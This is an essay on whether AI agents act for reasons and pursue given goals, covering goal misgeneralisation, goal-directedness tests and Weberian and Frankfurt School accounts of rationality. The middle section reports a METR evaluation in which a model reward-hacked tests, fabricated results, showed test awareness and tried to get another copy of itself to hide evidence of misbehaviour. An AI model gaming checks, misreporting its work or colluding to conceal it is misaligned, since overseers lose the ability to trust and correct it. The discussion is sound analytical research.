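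The theorem also applies to any architecture. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would meet the assumptions, and an observer could extract an accurate model from it. The table would contain the model in the sense that someone could work it out from the entries, much as someone could work out the rules of chess from a million recorded games. Richens and colleagues claim that the model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

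Information is an agent's reason for acting only if it helps explain why the agent acted. A driver may know that a bridge is icy but take the other road because it is prettier. The ice would have been a good reason to take that road, but it was not why she took it. To show that a system acts on its model, researchers would have to change the model and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Some have done this with neural networks trained on board games, by altering a network's internal representation of the board and checking that it then moves as if the position were different.

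### What philosophers require of an agent

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally use looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. Philosophers who write about artificial agents have proposed several intermediate conditions.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List starts from an account of agency that he and Philip Pettit developed for organisations such as companies and courts. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. This is close to the working definition of an agent as something whose behaviour comes from goals and information. The account doesn't require consciousness or a human-like brain, since a company has neither.

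Patrick Butlin's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) focuses more on how a system arrives at its actions. He argues that systems that learn from rewards meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. On his view, two Go programs could win equally often but differ in agency, because one searches through what could happen after each move and the other only reacts to the current position. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, do not count the lack of search in AlphaGo's policy network against it.

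Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), treats agency as a profile rather than a yes-or-no property. He assesses how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it can act for reasons. A chess engine plans well within a game but has little autonomy and affects almost nothing outside the board. A success rate is better evidence for some parts of this profile than for others. A system that completes tasks that take a person many hours can probably do something like planning, but its success does not show whether it acts for reasons.

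A profile is informative, but it can leave practical questions unanswered, such as whether a rule about agents applies to a certain product. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adopts a causal definition from Kenton and colleagues that gives a more definite test. It defines agents as systems that would change how they act if they were aware that their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails in the obvious case, because if someone rewires it so that the boiler cools the room, it will still switch the boiler on when the room is cold. A software-repair system that checks its results might pass, because it could notice if a command that used to save files began to delete them, and use another command.

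This test distinguishes systems that behave alike under ordinary conditions. While the boiler works normally, a thermostat and a person who wanted a warm room would flip the switch at the same moments. The test is also more practical than searching for goals inside a network, since an evaluator only has to change the effects of some actions and let the system discover this. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes might also distinguish a system's true goals from goals that happened to fit its behaviour under the original conditions. Passing would not be conclusive, because developers could train a system to handle common changes by rote. The evaluator would need changes that the developers had not anticipated.

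The evaluator also has to decide whether she is testing the language model or the whole system. In a repair system, the model might get no signal that a command had begun to delete files without its scaffold, which in turn needs the model in order to respond. List's comparison with companies helps here, because a company can pursue a policy that no employee has as a goal. If the whole system passes the test, the agent may be the system rather than the language model alone.

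## Do successful systems pursue the goals they are given?

An agent may pursue a goal other than its stated one. Developers mostly see whether a system reaches the stated goal, and a system with a different goal will also reach the stated one whenever both goals require the same actions.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which awards points for certain outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Suppose a robot carries a parcel to a customer's door every morning by the shortest route. A reward for delivering the parcel would explain this, but so would a reward for reaching the door, or a reward of zero for everything, because every route would then be equally good.

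In 2016 Amin and Singh separated two causes of this ambiguity. Some reward functions are rescaled versions of each other, so they lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Others lead to the same behaviour in every situation the researcher has seen, but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if the customer waits at the gate one morning, a robot rewarded for deliveries should stop there, while a robot rewarded for reaching the door should go past her.

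A researcher who can design an agent's environments will learn more about its goal than one who only watches. Raghu Arghal and colleagues note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent acts optimally and keeps the same goal in every new environment, and if the experimenter can observe everything and design the environments freely. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions. If an agent makes mistakes, for example, a detour could be an error or a sign of another goal.

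In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what an observer can predict about a system's behaviour after something in its environment changes. Their assumptions are very favourable to the observer. She knows the system's goal, and the system always chooses what it believes will best achieve that goal. The system also has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where she watches it.

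One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximize recoveries. In their figures, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure, and B cures all of them while A cures half. Among the other 60%, each treatment cures a third. B therefore cures 60% of patients overall and A cures 40%, so the system prescribes B.

Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nobody has seen how the 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy. B will still cure the 40% whose blood pressure was already healthy, and it could cure anywhere from none to all of the others, so its success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A's could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The system may believe that B is still better or that A is now better, and either belief is consistent with everything the observer has seen.

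The system's choice would be easy to predict if the new condition had been common before. If 90% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure, B's range would be 90% to 100% and A's would be 45% to 55%, so the system would have to choose B. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour she has recorded.

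The problem gets worse if the system has learned a proxy, a goal that usually goes together with the intended one. In the original example, the system could rate B at most 40 percentage points worse than A. If it instead pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover, it could rate B up to 64 points worse. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, she can infer nothing about the system's choice from its past behaviour.

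These limits apply to what an observer can prove. She might still guess that the system will keep prescribing B, and might usually be right. But her guess relies on an assumption about how the system generalises, which its past successes can't confirm.

### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers had discussed the danger of proxy goals since at least 2016, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) provided the first experimental demonstrations of it.

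Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. During training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still had the skill to avoid the obstacles.

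Much of this would have been hard to see from the agent's success rate alone. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it without pursuing it. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

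Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more often when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of its training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. The original training levels also varied, since a program generated their layouts, but that variety taught the agent to deal with obstacles and gave it no information about whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. Success on a wide range of tasks can therefore be good evidence of ability without being evidence about the goal, if none of the tasks separates the stated goal from its proxies.

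Even "the end of the level" was ambiguous, because the agent could have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it went through and kept going. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence did not noticeably change them. A researcher who had inferred the system's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

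In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. The agent's performance in training would have been the same whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, so that performance could not show whether it had learned the goal they intended.

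To address the objection that the CoinRun agent had no goal, only a habit of moving right, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices. In a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that kept going to where its target had been during training. It gave less than 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The method thus distinguishes a system with the wrong goal from one that has stopped functioning. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so nobody has used it to determine whether the CoinRun agent had a goal. The argument that it did rests on its getting past obstacles in layouts that each had to be handled separately.

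### Abilities that a system leaves unused

A system may also pursue its stated goal without much effort. A success rate can't distinguish low effort from low ability, and neither can the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

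GD = (actual − random) ÷ (full use − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result on a task, "random" is the average result of acting at random, and "full use" is the best average result a system with the model's abilities could achieve.

In a made-up example, the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 14 cm. The model would reach 18 cm if it made full use of its abilities, but it reaches 17 cm, so its score is (17 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14) = 0.75. A clumsier model that could reach only 16 cm, and did, would score 1 despite building a shorter tower. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

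The difficult part is estimating what full use would achieve. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones and tested the model on each one separately. Their blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error. The researchers recorded the model's errors in a separate test where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made similar errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of its towers as the figure for full use.

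There were four main tasks:

- **Gathering information:** build the tallest two-block tower, after measuring the blocks.
- **Thinking:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- **Planning and building:** find such a division and build it, although one action in five may change at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
- **Everything combined:** build two nearly equal towers without knowing the heights in advance.

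The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities.

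The scores depended on more than performance. No model did the planning and building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but no better than other models on the full task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly general about a model.

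Instructions changed the results only somewhat. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when the prompt said that its answer didn't matter. But even with the encouraging prompt, it used far less than its full ability. The newer models that Zhou and Ackerman tested also did better work when told that performance was important, so the models of early 2025 are not the only ones that leave ability unused.

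Everitt and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their method. A model might do badly because it plans poorly and doesn't see how the parts of a task fit together. The researchers checked the records and found that models nearly always had the right idea, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks. If it is careless there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers suggest that a reliable measure would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

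Everitt and colleagues also tested only how strongly models pursue the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with those goals has a reason to stop measuring. They compare this to people and animals, which trade off an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. A low score can therefore mean that a system pursues every goal weakly, or that it is balancing the stated goal against others not in the prompt.

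The eight models are several generations old, so their scores can't be applied to current systems. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before they answer, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The distinction between ability and its use doesn't depend on which models were tested. An evaluator who sees a system fail still has to find out what it was able to do before concluding that it wasn't trying.

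### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues looked for proxy goals in a more recent language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls and had to move to a goal square, one step at a time. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. An agent like the one in CoinRun would have failed after the swap, because its target would then lie in the opposite direction.

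They then added keys. When the model needed a key to open a locked door in its way, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key.

This is a slight distraction, much weaker than the rival goal in CoinRun. About 97% of the moves in those runs were optimal, and about 2% were wrong moves towards the key, some of which would have happened by chance. In a further test, the model had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

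The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When there were more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. In both cases the system was drawn to keys, which are usually a means to the goal, even when they were no use.

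Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity to see whether its wrong moves came from wrong beliefs. They trained a probe to decode from this activity what the model represented in each square. The probe was correct roughly 70% of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it was much less accurate about walls.

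They then checked the model's mistakes against these decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from a wrong map rather than from not pursuing the goal, as when a driver with an out-of-date map takes a wrong turn on the way to her destination. Someone who looked only at the model's behaviour would count these mistakes as evidence that it was not pursuing the goal.

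The figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the decoded maps also matched the model's choices less well than the real grids did. The researchers think this is partly because they had to pick a single square each for the model and the goal, when the model's own representation was blurred.

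Other probes found signs of planning. Before the model began reasoning, a probe predicted its first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. After reasoning, accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%, but predictions of sequences of five or more moves got worse. The model may drop the longer plan as it chooses its next move.

To test whether the model uses its map, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The probes therefore show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information in the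 form the probes read.

### Three scores for one model

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent scored badly when conditions changed. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Training may encourage this because any method that passes an automatic check earns the reward.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

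| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

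OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, but the findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges, in its own account of the model, that the model cheated and fabricated research results.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure at the stated goal. This is the right rule for anyone who wants the task done, since a program that only appears to work is useless to them. As a measure of ability, though, the rule assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting cheating as success assumes that it could have. The results can't show which assumption is correct, because the model never tried to solve the task honestly. Everitt and colleagues tried to fill this same gap by testing abilities separately.

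Cheating can also be skilled pursuit of another goal, such as getting a high score, in which case the model's cheating is evidence of competence rather than weakness. METR's other observations give this reading some support. The model showed considerable awareness that it was in a test and reasoned about the test environment. The incidents that OpenAI shared also included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is much easier to explain if the model was trying to get away with something than if it had merely misunderstood its task.

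A narrower possible explanation is that training left the model with habits that tend to raise scores, without anything that works as a goal of scoring highly. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. If a small change in wording makes a large difference, the instructions may not have made clear to the model what was allowed, and a fixed goal of scoring highly becomes a less likely explanation.

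Neither reading shows that the model is irrational in the decision theorist's sense, because taking the easiest route to a high score is a good choice for an agent that prefers high scores. By Russell and Norvig's definition, cheating was rational if the designer chose the recorded score as the performance measure, but not if the measure was a working solution.

More tests could help decide between the explanations. An evaluator could close the loophole and set the same task again. If the model then solves it properly, it already had the ability but did not use it for the stated goal. If it fails, it was relying on the loophole. The evaluator could also leave the loophole open and explicitly forbid its use. If the model stops cheating, it may have misunderstood the task at first, though it may also have learned to be careful when someone mentions the rules. If it keeps cheating and hides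 what it has done, misunderstanding is no longer a plausible explanation.

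## Would an efficient machine be rational in Weber's sense?

A system that cheats its way to a high score may be choosing well by the standard of decision theory. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described a more demanding kind of rationality, which he called *Zweckrationalität*, or purposive rationality. People often mistake it for efficiency, which is reaching a given end with as little waste as possible. On that mistaken reading, any efficient machine would be purposively rational.

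### Behaviour with a meaning

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a posthumous translation of the first part of *Economy and Society*, Weber (1947) defines action as human behaviour to which the person attaches a subjective meaning. The meaning is what she thinks she is doing and why, even if she is mistaken. An accidental collision between two cyclists is like a natural event, but their attempts to avoid each other and their argument afterwards are action. Deliberately doing nothing also counts as action.

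An observer can often see what someone is doing without knowing the motive. A man chopping wood may be earning a wage, stocking up on fuel, enjoying himself or working off his anger. Weber warns that very different motives can produce similar behaviour, so even the most convincing interpretation is only a hypothesis until other evidence supports it. His essay *Ueber einige Kategorien der verstehenden Soziologie* (1913), on the basic categories of interpretive sociology, describes successive owners of a business who may seek the same profits in the same way and get the same result, despite having opposite characters and motives. Success therefore does not establish a person's motive, just as it did not establish one for the robot that delivered parcels.

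Weber classifies actions by what determines them. Each of his four types could lead someone to return a lost wallet.

| Type | What determines the action | Why she returns the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Purposive-rational | A weighing of ends, means and side effects | The likely reward is worth the trip across town |
| Value-rational | A conscious belief that the act is right in itself, whatever its prospects of success | Honesty requires it, even if nobody thanks her |
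| Affectual | A feeling | She pities the owner |
| Traditional | Long habit | Her family has always handed in what it finds |

Most real actions combine several types. Behavior driven by habit or strong feeling is a borderline case of action, because a person may react almost automatically. Weber designed the types as pure models to compare with what people actually do. To explain a general's decisions in the war of 1866, for example, a historian first works out what the general would have done with full knowledge of both sides, then looks for what caused his actual decisions to differ. Weber denied that using a rational model implied that people mostly act rationally, or that rational action is better.

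An action can be value-rational without succeeding. A man who hides a refugee because he believes it is his duty has acted rationally in this sense even if the police find them both. Unlike someone carried away by pity, he is clear about the value he serves and consistently plans his actions around it. If an AI system declined a task out of such a conviction, an evaluator would record a failure.

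### What the purposive actor weighs

Suppose a planner wants to reduce traffic in a town centre. If she is fully purposive in Weber's sense, she compares means, such as a bypass and a charge for driving into town. She weighs the end against side effects, since the bypass would destroy a wood and the charge might hurt shopkeepers. She also weighs it against other ends, such as a clinic the town could build with the same money. A study of efficiency would cover only the choice between the bypass and the charge. A planner who built the cheapest effective bypass without considering the wood or the clinic would be efficient but far from fully purposive.

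Weber makes a similar distinction in his writing on economics. An engineer solving a technical problem takes the end as settled and looks for the best means, whereas economic action involves choosing prudently between ends when there are not enough means for all of them.

Weber allows two ways of choosing between ends. The planner may decide by her convictions, for example by ruling out any harm to ancient woodland, and then she is purposive-rational only in her choice of means. Or she may take her wants as given, rank them by urgency and satisfy as many as she can in that order. Weber links the second way to the economists' principle of marginal utility, and it is close to maximising expected utility. He doesn't ask her to justify the wants. He even says that devotion to an absolute value is always irrational from the standpoint of purposive rationality, because the more unconditional the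 devotion is, the less she considers the consequences.

Equating *Zweckrationalität* with efficiency has some basis in Weber's own usage. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited the translation, points out that Weber later tends to use the term for the choice of means alone, and that "expediency" is then often a good translation. Parsons also made the original definition harder to follow by translating the term as "rational orientation to a system of discrete individual ends". The German text, which the study site Lernhelfer reprints, has no such phrase. It begins with the actor's expectations of how things and other people will behave, which she uses as conditions or means for reaching her ends. In Parsons's version too, these are "the actor's own rationally chosen ends", whereas a stated goal is, at least at first, someone else's end.

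### Rational from the inside, correct from the outside

Weber's 1913 essay defines purposive rationality entirely from the actor's point of view, as having a clear end and using means that she believes will achieve it. Weber has a separate term, *Richtigkeitsrationalität* (correctness rationality), for action that fits what is objectively valid, as far as the researcher can judge. The first depends on the expectations the actor actually had, and the second on those that sound experience would have justified.

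An action does not have to succeed to be purposively rational in Weber's sense. His example is magic. A farmer who believes that sacrificing a goat will end a drought may compare the value of the goat with the value of the harvest, and choose the cheapest animal he thinks the god will accept. His action is highly purposive, although the researcher considers its premise false and the sacrifice will not bring rain. Weber thought that people guided by magic often act more purposively than people with a non-magical religion. As the world loses its magic, he argued, religion increasingly has to rely on inner conviction or mystical experience, which are not means to anything.

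Success is not sufficient for rationality either, because people can use the right means without choosing them as means. A baker might leave her dough overnight only because her mother did, and make better bread than a rival who hurries. According to *Ueber einige Kategorien der verstehenden Soziologie*, practices that look purposive have often begun from quite irrational motives. They survived as "adapted", and sometimes spread everywhere, because later conditions made them technically correct. Weber also mentions Nietzsche's theory of resentment, which explains moral attitudes by an unadmitted interest. Such conduct can serve someone's interests very well without her having planned it.

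Correct action can still fail through bad luck. Weber expected a close match with the correct type to be a decisive cause of success in most cases, so success is some evidence that a method is correct, but it does not show that the actor chose the method because it was correct.

Reinforcement learning resembles the way customs develop in Weber's account. It strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, however it arose. Training can therefore leave a system with a highly correct method for its task, even though the system has never compared that method with any other.

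### A benefits office that makes no mistakes

Weber also distinguished two kinds of rationality in institutions. In economic life, formal rationality is the extent to which people can calculate, and do calculate, above all in money. Substantive rationality is the extent to which the results meet some standard of value, such as equality or military strength. The same economy can be rational by one such standard and irrational by another. In law and administration, as the political theorist Jon Elster explains, formal rationality mainly means making individual decisions by general rules, not reasoning about means and ends. Elster adds that Weber thought formal rationality could itself be a means, for example to keep the economically powerful in their position.

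Weber thought that a modern bureaucracy, with its trained officials, hierarchy and written files, was more precise, faster and more reliable than older forms of administration. It can be very good at reaching the ends that a parliament, monarch or party sets for it, and after a revolution the same officials can work for the new rulers. In a 1918 essay, Weber called bureaucracy a living machine and described both it and lifeless machines as congealed mind, meaning human thought that has hardened into a structure. Max Horkheimer of the Frankfurt School later drew on Weber for a much more hostile account of modern reason.

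A benefits system can show how formal and substantive rationality come apart. Suppose a benefit pays 500 a month, minus half of any income above 400 received in that calendar month. A cleaner earns 600 a month, so she normally receives 500 − 0.5 × 200 = 400. Her employer pays her on the first of the month, or on the Friday before if the first falls on a weekend. When that happens, she gets two wages in one month and none in the next. The automated system pays her:

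- 500 − 0.5 × (1,200 − 400) = 100 in the month with two wages
- 500 in the month with none

She receives 600 over the two months instead of 800, although she did the same work for the same pay. The system has applied the rule exactly and would pay anyone else with the same income the same amount. An auditor who checked payments against the rule would find no errors, and the system's formal rationality could hardly be higher.

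If the benefit exists to support people on low wages, the result is substantively irrational, because a change of pay date doesn't change how much help she needs. If the government mainly wants to save money, the result is a success. An official with discretion could count the early wage towards the following month, but then two people in the same position might receive different amounts, and nobody could work out a payment in advance. A rule that averaged income over three months would largely solve the problem without discretion. But somebody would first have to notice the problem, and it's possible to apply the old rule perfectly without noticing it.

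Weber would not have called the office an agent, because he held that only individuals act. On his view, when we say a state or a company does something, we are describing what the people in it do. List and Pettit, however, count companies as agents. In an office with human staff, an official may apply the rule because she is paid to, out of duty, or from habit. If software replaces her, the office's payments may stay the same. For Weber, the only people still acting would be those who write the rule and those who build and run the software.

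### An AI agent with a task

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its data-storage bill by 30%. The agent lists the files and estimates what it would save by deleting, compressing or moving them. It tries one method on a small folder and switches to another when the savings fall short. The agent's behavior has the outward form of choosing means, since it relies on expectations about how files and programs will behave.

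An efficient machine may also weigh side effects. Deleting old records might be the quickest way to save 30%, but the company's auditors will need them. An agent that compresses the records instead and saves only 25% has missed the stated goal but may be closer to purposive rationality. It could also be following a fixed rule against deleting records. An evaluator could test for this by varying the importance of the records and the size of the saving. An agent that weighs side effects should delete the records when they hardly matter and the saving is large, and keep them when they are vital. One that always keeps them could be following a rule, a trained habit, or something that works like a value-rational commitment.

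Weighing ends against each other is a harder test. An employee with the same task can weigh it against ends of her own, such as earning her wage or getting home early. An artificial agent would also need ends that could compete with its assignment. The utilities researchers have fitted to language models' choices look like a ranking of wants, but in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models did no better work when the reward was an outcome they ranked highly.

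Even an agent that passed all these tests would not be acting, in Weber's sense, unless its behaviour had a meaning for it. His definition mentions only human behaviour, but we would learn nothing about machines by excluding them by definition, so his reasons are more useful. Weber says that we can understand a machine only through the purposes people make and use it for. He lists the production rate of machines, along with rainfall and death rates, among the statistics of processes without meaning. An AI agent's success rate would then belong with them, however precisely researchers measured it.

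That view fits a thermostat well but is less convincing for an agent that does something no maker or user intended, such as hiding evidence of its own misbehaviour. A Weberian could still explain this by the agent's training and treat it as a process without meaning, as Weber treated fatigue and habituation in people. Observers who find it easier to explain the behaviour by what the agent was trying to hide would need to show that their explanation is more than a convenient way of predicting it.

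Weber left open whether the behavior of other species has meaning for them. He thought that many animals understand commands and react to them in ways that are partly conscious and learned, but that people had no reliable way of finding out an animal's state of mind. Parsons added in a note that language is perhaps the most important evidence we have of such states. AI agents do use language, and the storage agent might write that it kept the records for the auditors. But its language model learned from text in which people explain their choices, so it could produce that explanation even if the auditors had nothing to do with its decision. An evaluator could tell the agent that the auditors already have copies and see whether it then deletes the records. This would show whether the auditors' need for the records affects what the agent does, but not whether that need means anything to it.

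The answer depends partly on whose reading of "meaning" one accepts. Parsons thought the essential question was whether describing behaviour in terms of meanings is useful for analysing it, not whether the actor is conscious of them. This is close to Dennett's view, and by that standard an AI agent could qualify as an actor. Weber himself accepted that people are at most half-conscious of the meaning of most of what they do. But in the 1913 essay, action is purposive-rational in the full sense only if the actor is fully conscious of her ends and consciously chooses means that she considers adequate. A system without consciousness could not meet that condition, however carefully it weighed its options. Its methods could still be correct, and its success would be evidence of that.

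### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas argues that Weber's view of rationality was too narrow. In the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he begins his discussion of Weber with the studies of religion, where he finds a broader idea of what it means for a culture to become more rational. People can make their moral beliefs more systematic, for example, as well as their methods of production. But when Weber assessed how rational modern society had become, he looked mainly at the spread of purposive action in business and the state. Habermas blames this partly on Weber's theory of action, which is based on purposive rationality.

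The website Social Theory Applied (2014) traces the problem to the "philosophy of consciousness", a tradition that starts from a single mind facing a world of objects. A theorist who starts there can easily describe how someone gets what she wants from the world, but not how people come to agree, which is the subject of Habermas's theory of communicative rationality. Habermas did find more than purposive action in Weber. *A look into the formulation of the concept of communicative action* describes how he searched Weber's account of value-rational action for signs of a second concept of action.

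The cleaner who lost 200 might say that the benefit rule is unfair. A sociologist who follows Weber would record that she believes this and that the officials believe the rule is legitimate, then study how these beliefs affect what people do. According to Habermas, political science also came to treat legitimacy as a question about which beliefs people hold, and so stopped connecting it with what is rational. He thinks it also makes sense to ask whether the cleaner is right.

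A Weberian can answer that Weber counted both purposive and value-rational action as rational. His distinction between formal and substantive rationality also allows for perfectly calculated results that are terrible by the standards people care about. He had a good reason to measure modernisation by the spread of calculation and rules, because people who disagree about justice can still agree on whether an office keeps accurate accounts. To measure moral progress as well, he would have had to decide whose morality counted, and he thought no science could settle that.

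This answer defends Weber's description of societies better than it defends his concept of reason. Weber could say that the cleaner's demand for fairness is clear and that she acts on it consistently, but he could say the same of an official who believes the poor deserve to suffer. If there can be better reasons for one of these positions than for the other, an agent that weighs means, side effects and competing ends perfectly may still be unable to do something reason requires. Otherwise, Habermas has not shown that Weber's two kinds of rational action leave anything out.

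## Why did the Frankfurt School deny that skill at means is reason?

Habermas's teachers thought that Weber's account left out the ability to judge whether an end is worth having. They belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers and social scientists around the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt, which Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) directed from 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, the Gestapo seized the Institute's building soon after Hitler came to power, and Horkheimer moved the Institute to New York. In America in the 1940s, he wrote his main works on reason, after fascism had given him an example of efficiency serving terrible ends.

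### Subjective and objective reason

*Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer 1947) starts from what an ordinary person means by "reason". In this ordinary sense, reasonable things are useful, and a reasonable person can work out what is useful to her. Horkheimer calls this ability subjective reason. It consists of classifying, inferring and deducing, whatever the subject matter, and ultimately of calculating probabilities to fit the right means to a given end. An agent that maximises expected utility does this, so decision theory can be read as a precise account of subjective reason.

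Objective reason judges the ends themselves. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists believed that reality has a rational order in which human aims have their place, and that a life is reasonable to the extent that it fits this order. They considered calculation a limited part of reason. Horkheimer doesn't reject calculation either, but he denies that skill at means is all there is to reason.

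His argument has four steps:

1. Subjective reason finds suitable means to ends that people take more or less for granted.
2. Objective reason judges whether those ends are worth having.
3. If only subjective reason counts as reason, nobody can call an ultimate end unreasonable.
4. Reason is then a tool for whoever sets the ends.

The third step depends on how people compare aims. Suppose a town council is choosing between a swimming pool and a library. If it wants healthier residents, it can conclude that it should build the pool. If someone asks whether health matters more than learning, the council can answer only by naming a further end that both serve, such as happiness. Eventually it will reach an end that serves no other, which subjective reason offers no way to assess. Horkheimer complains that "justice is better than injustice" has come to sound as meaningless as "an egg is better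 than milk".

Horkheimer uses the philosopher Bertrand Russell as an example. Russell held that ethical judgements have no property like truth, but he also wrote that he would see what is horrible as horrible. Horkheimer thought this was inconsistent and admired Russell for it.

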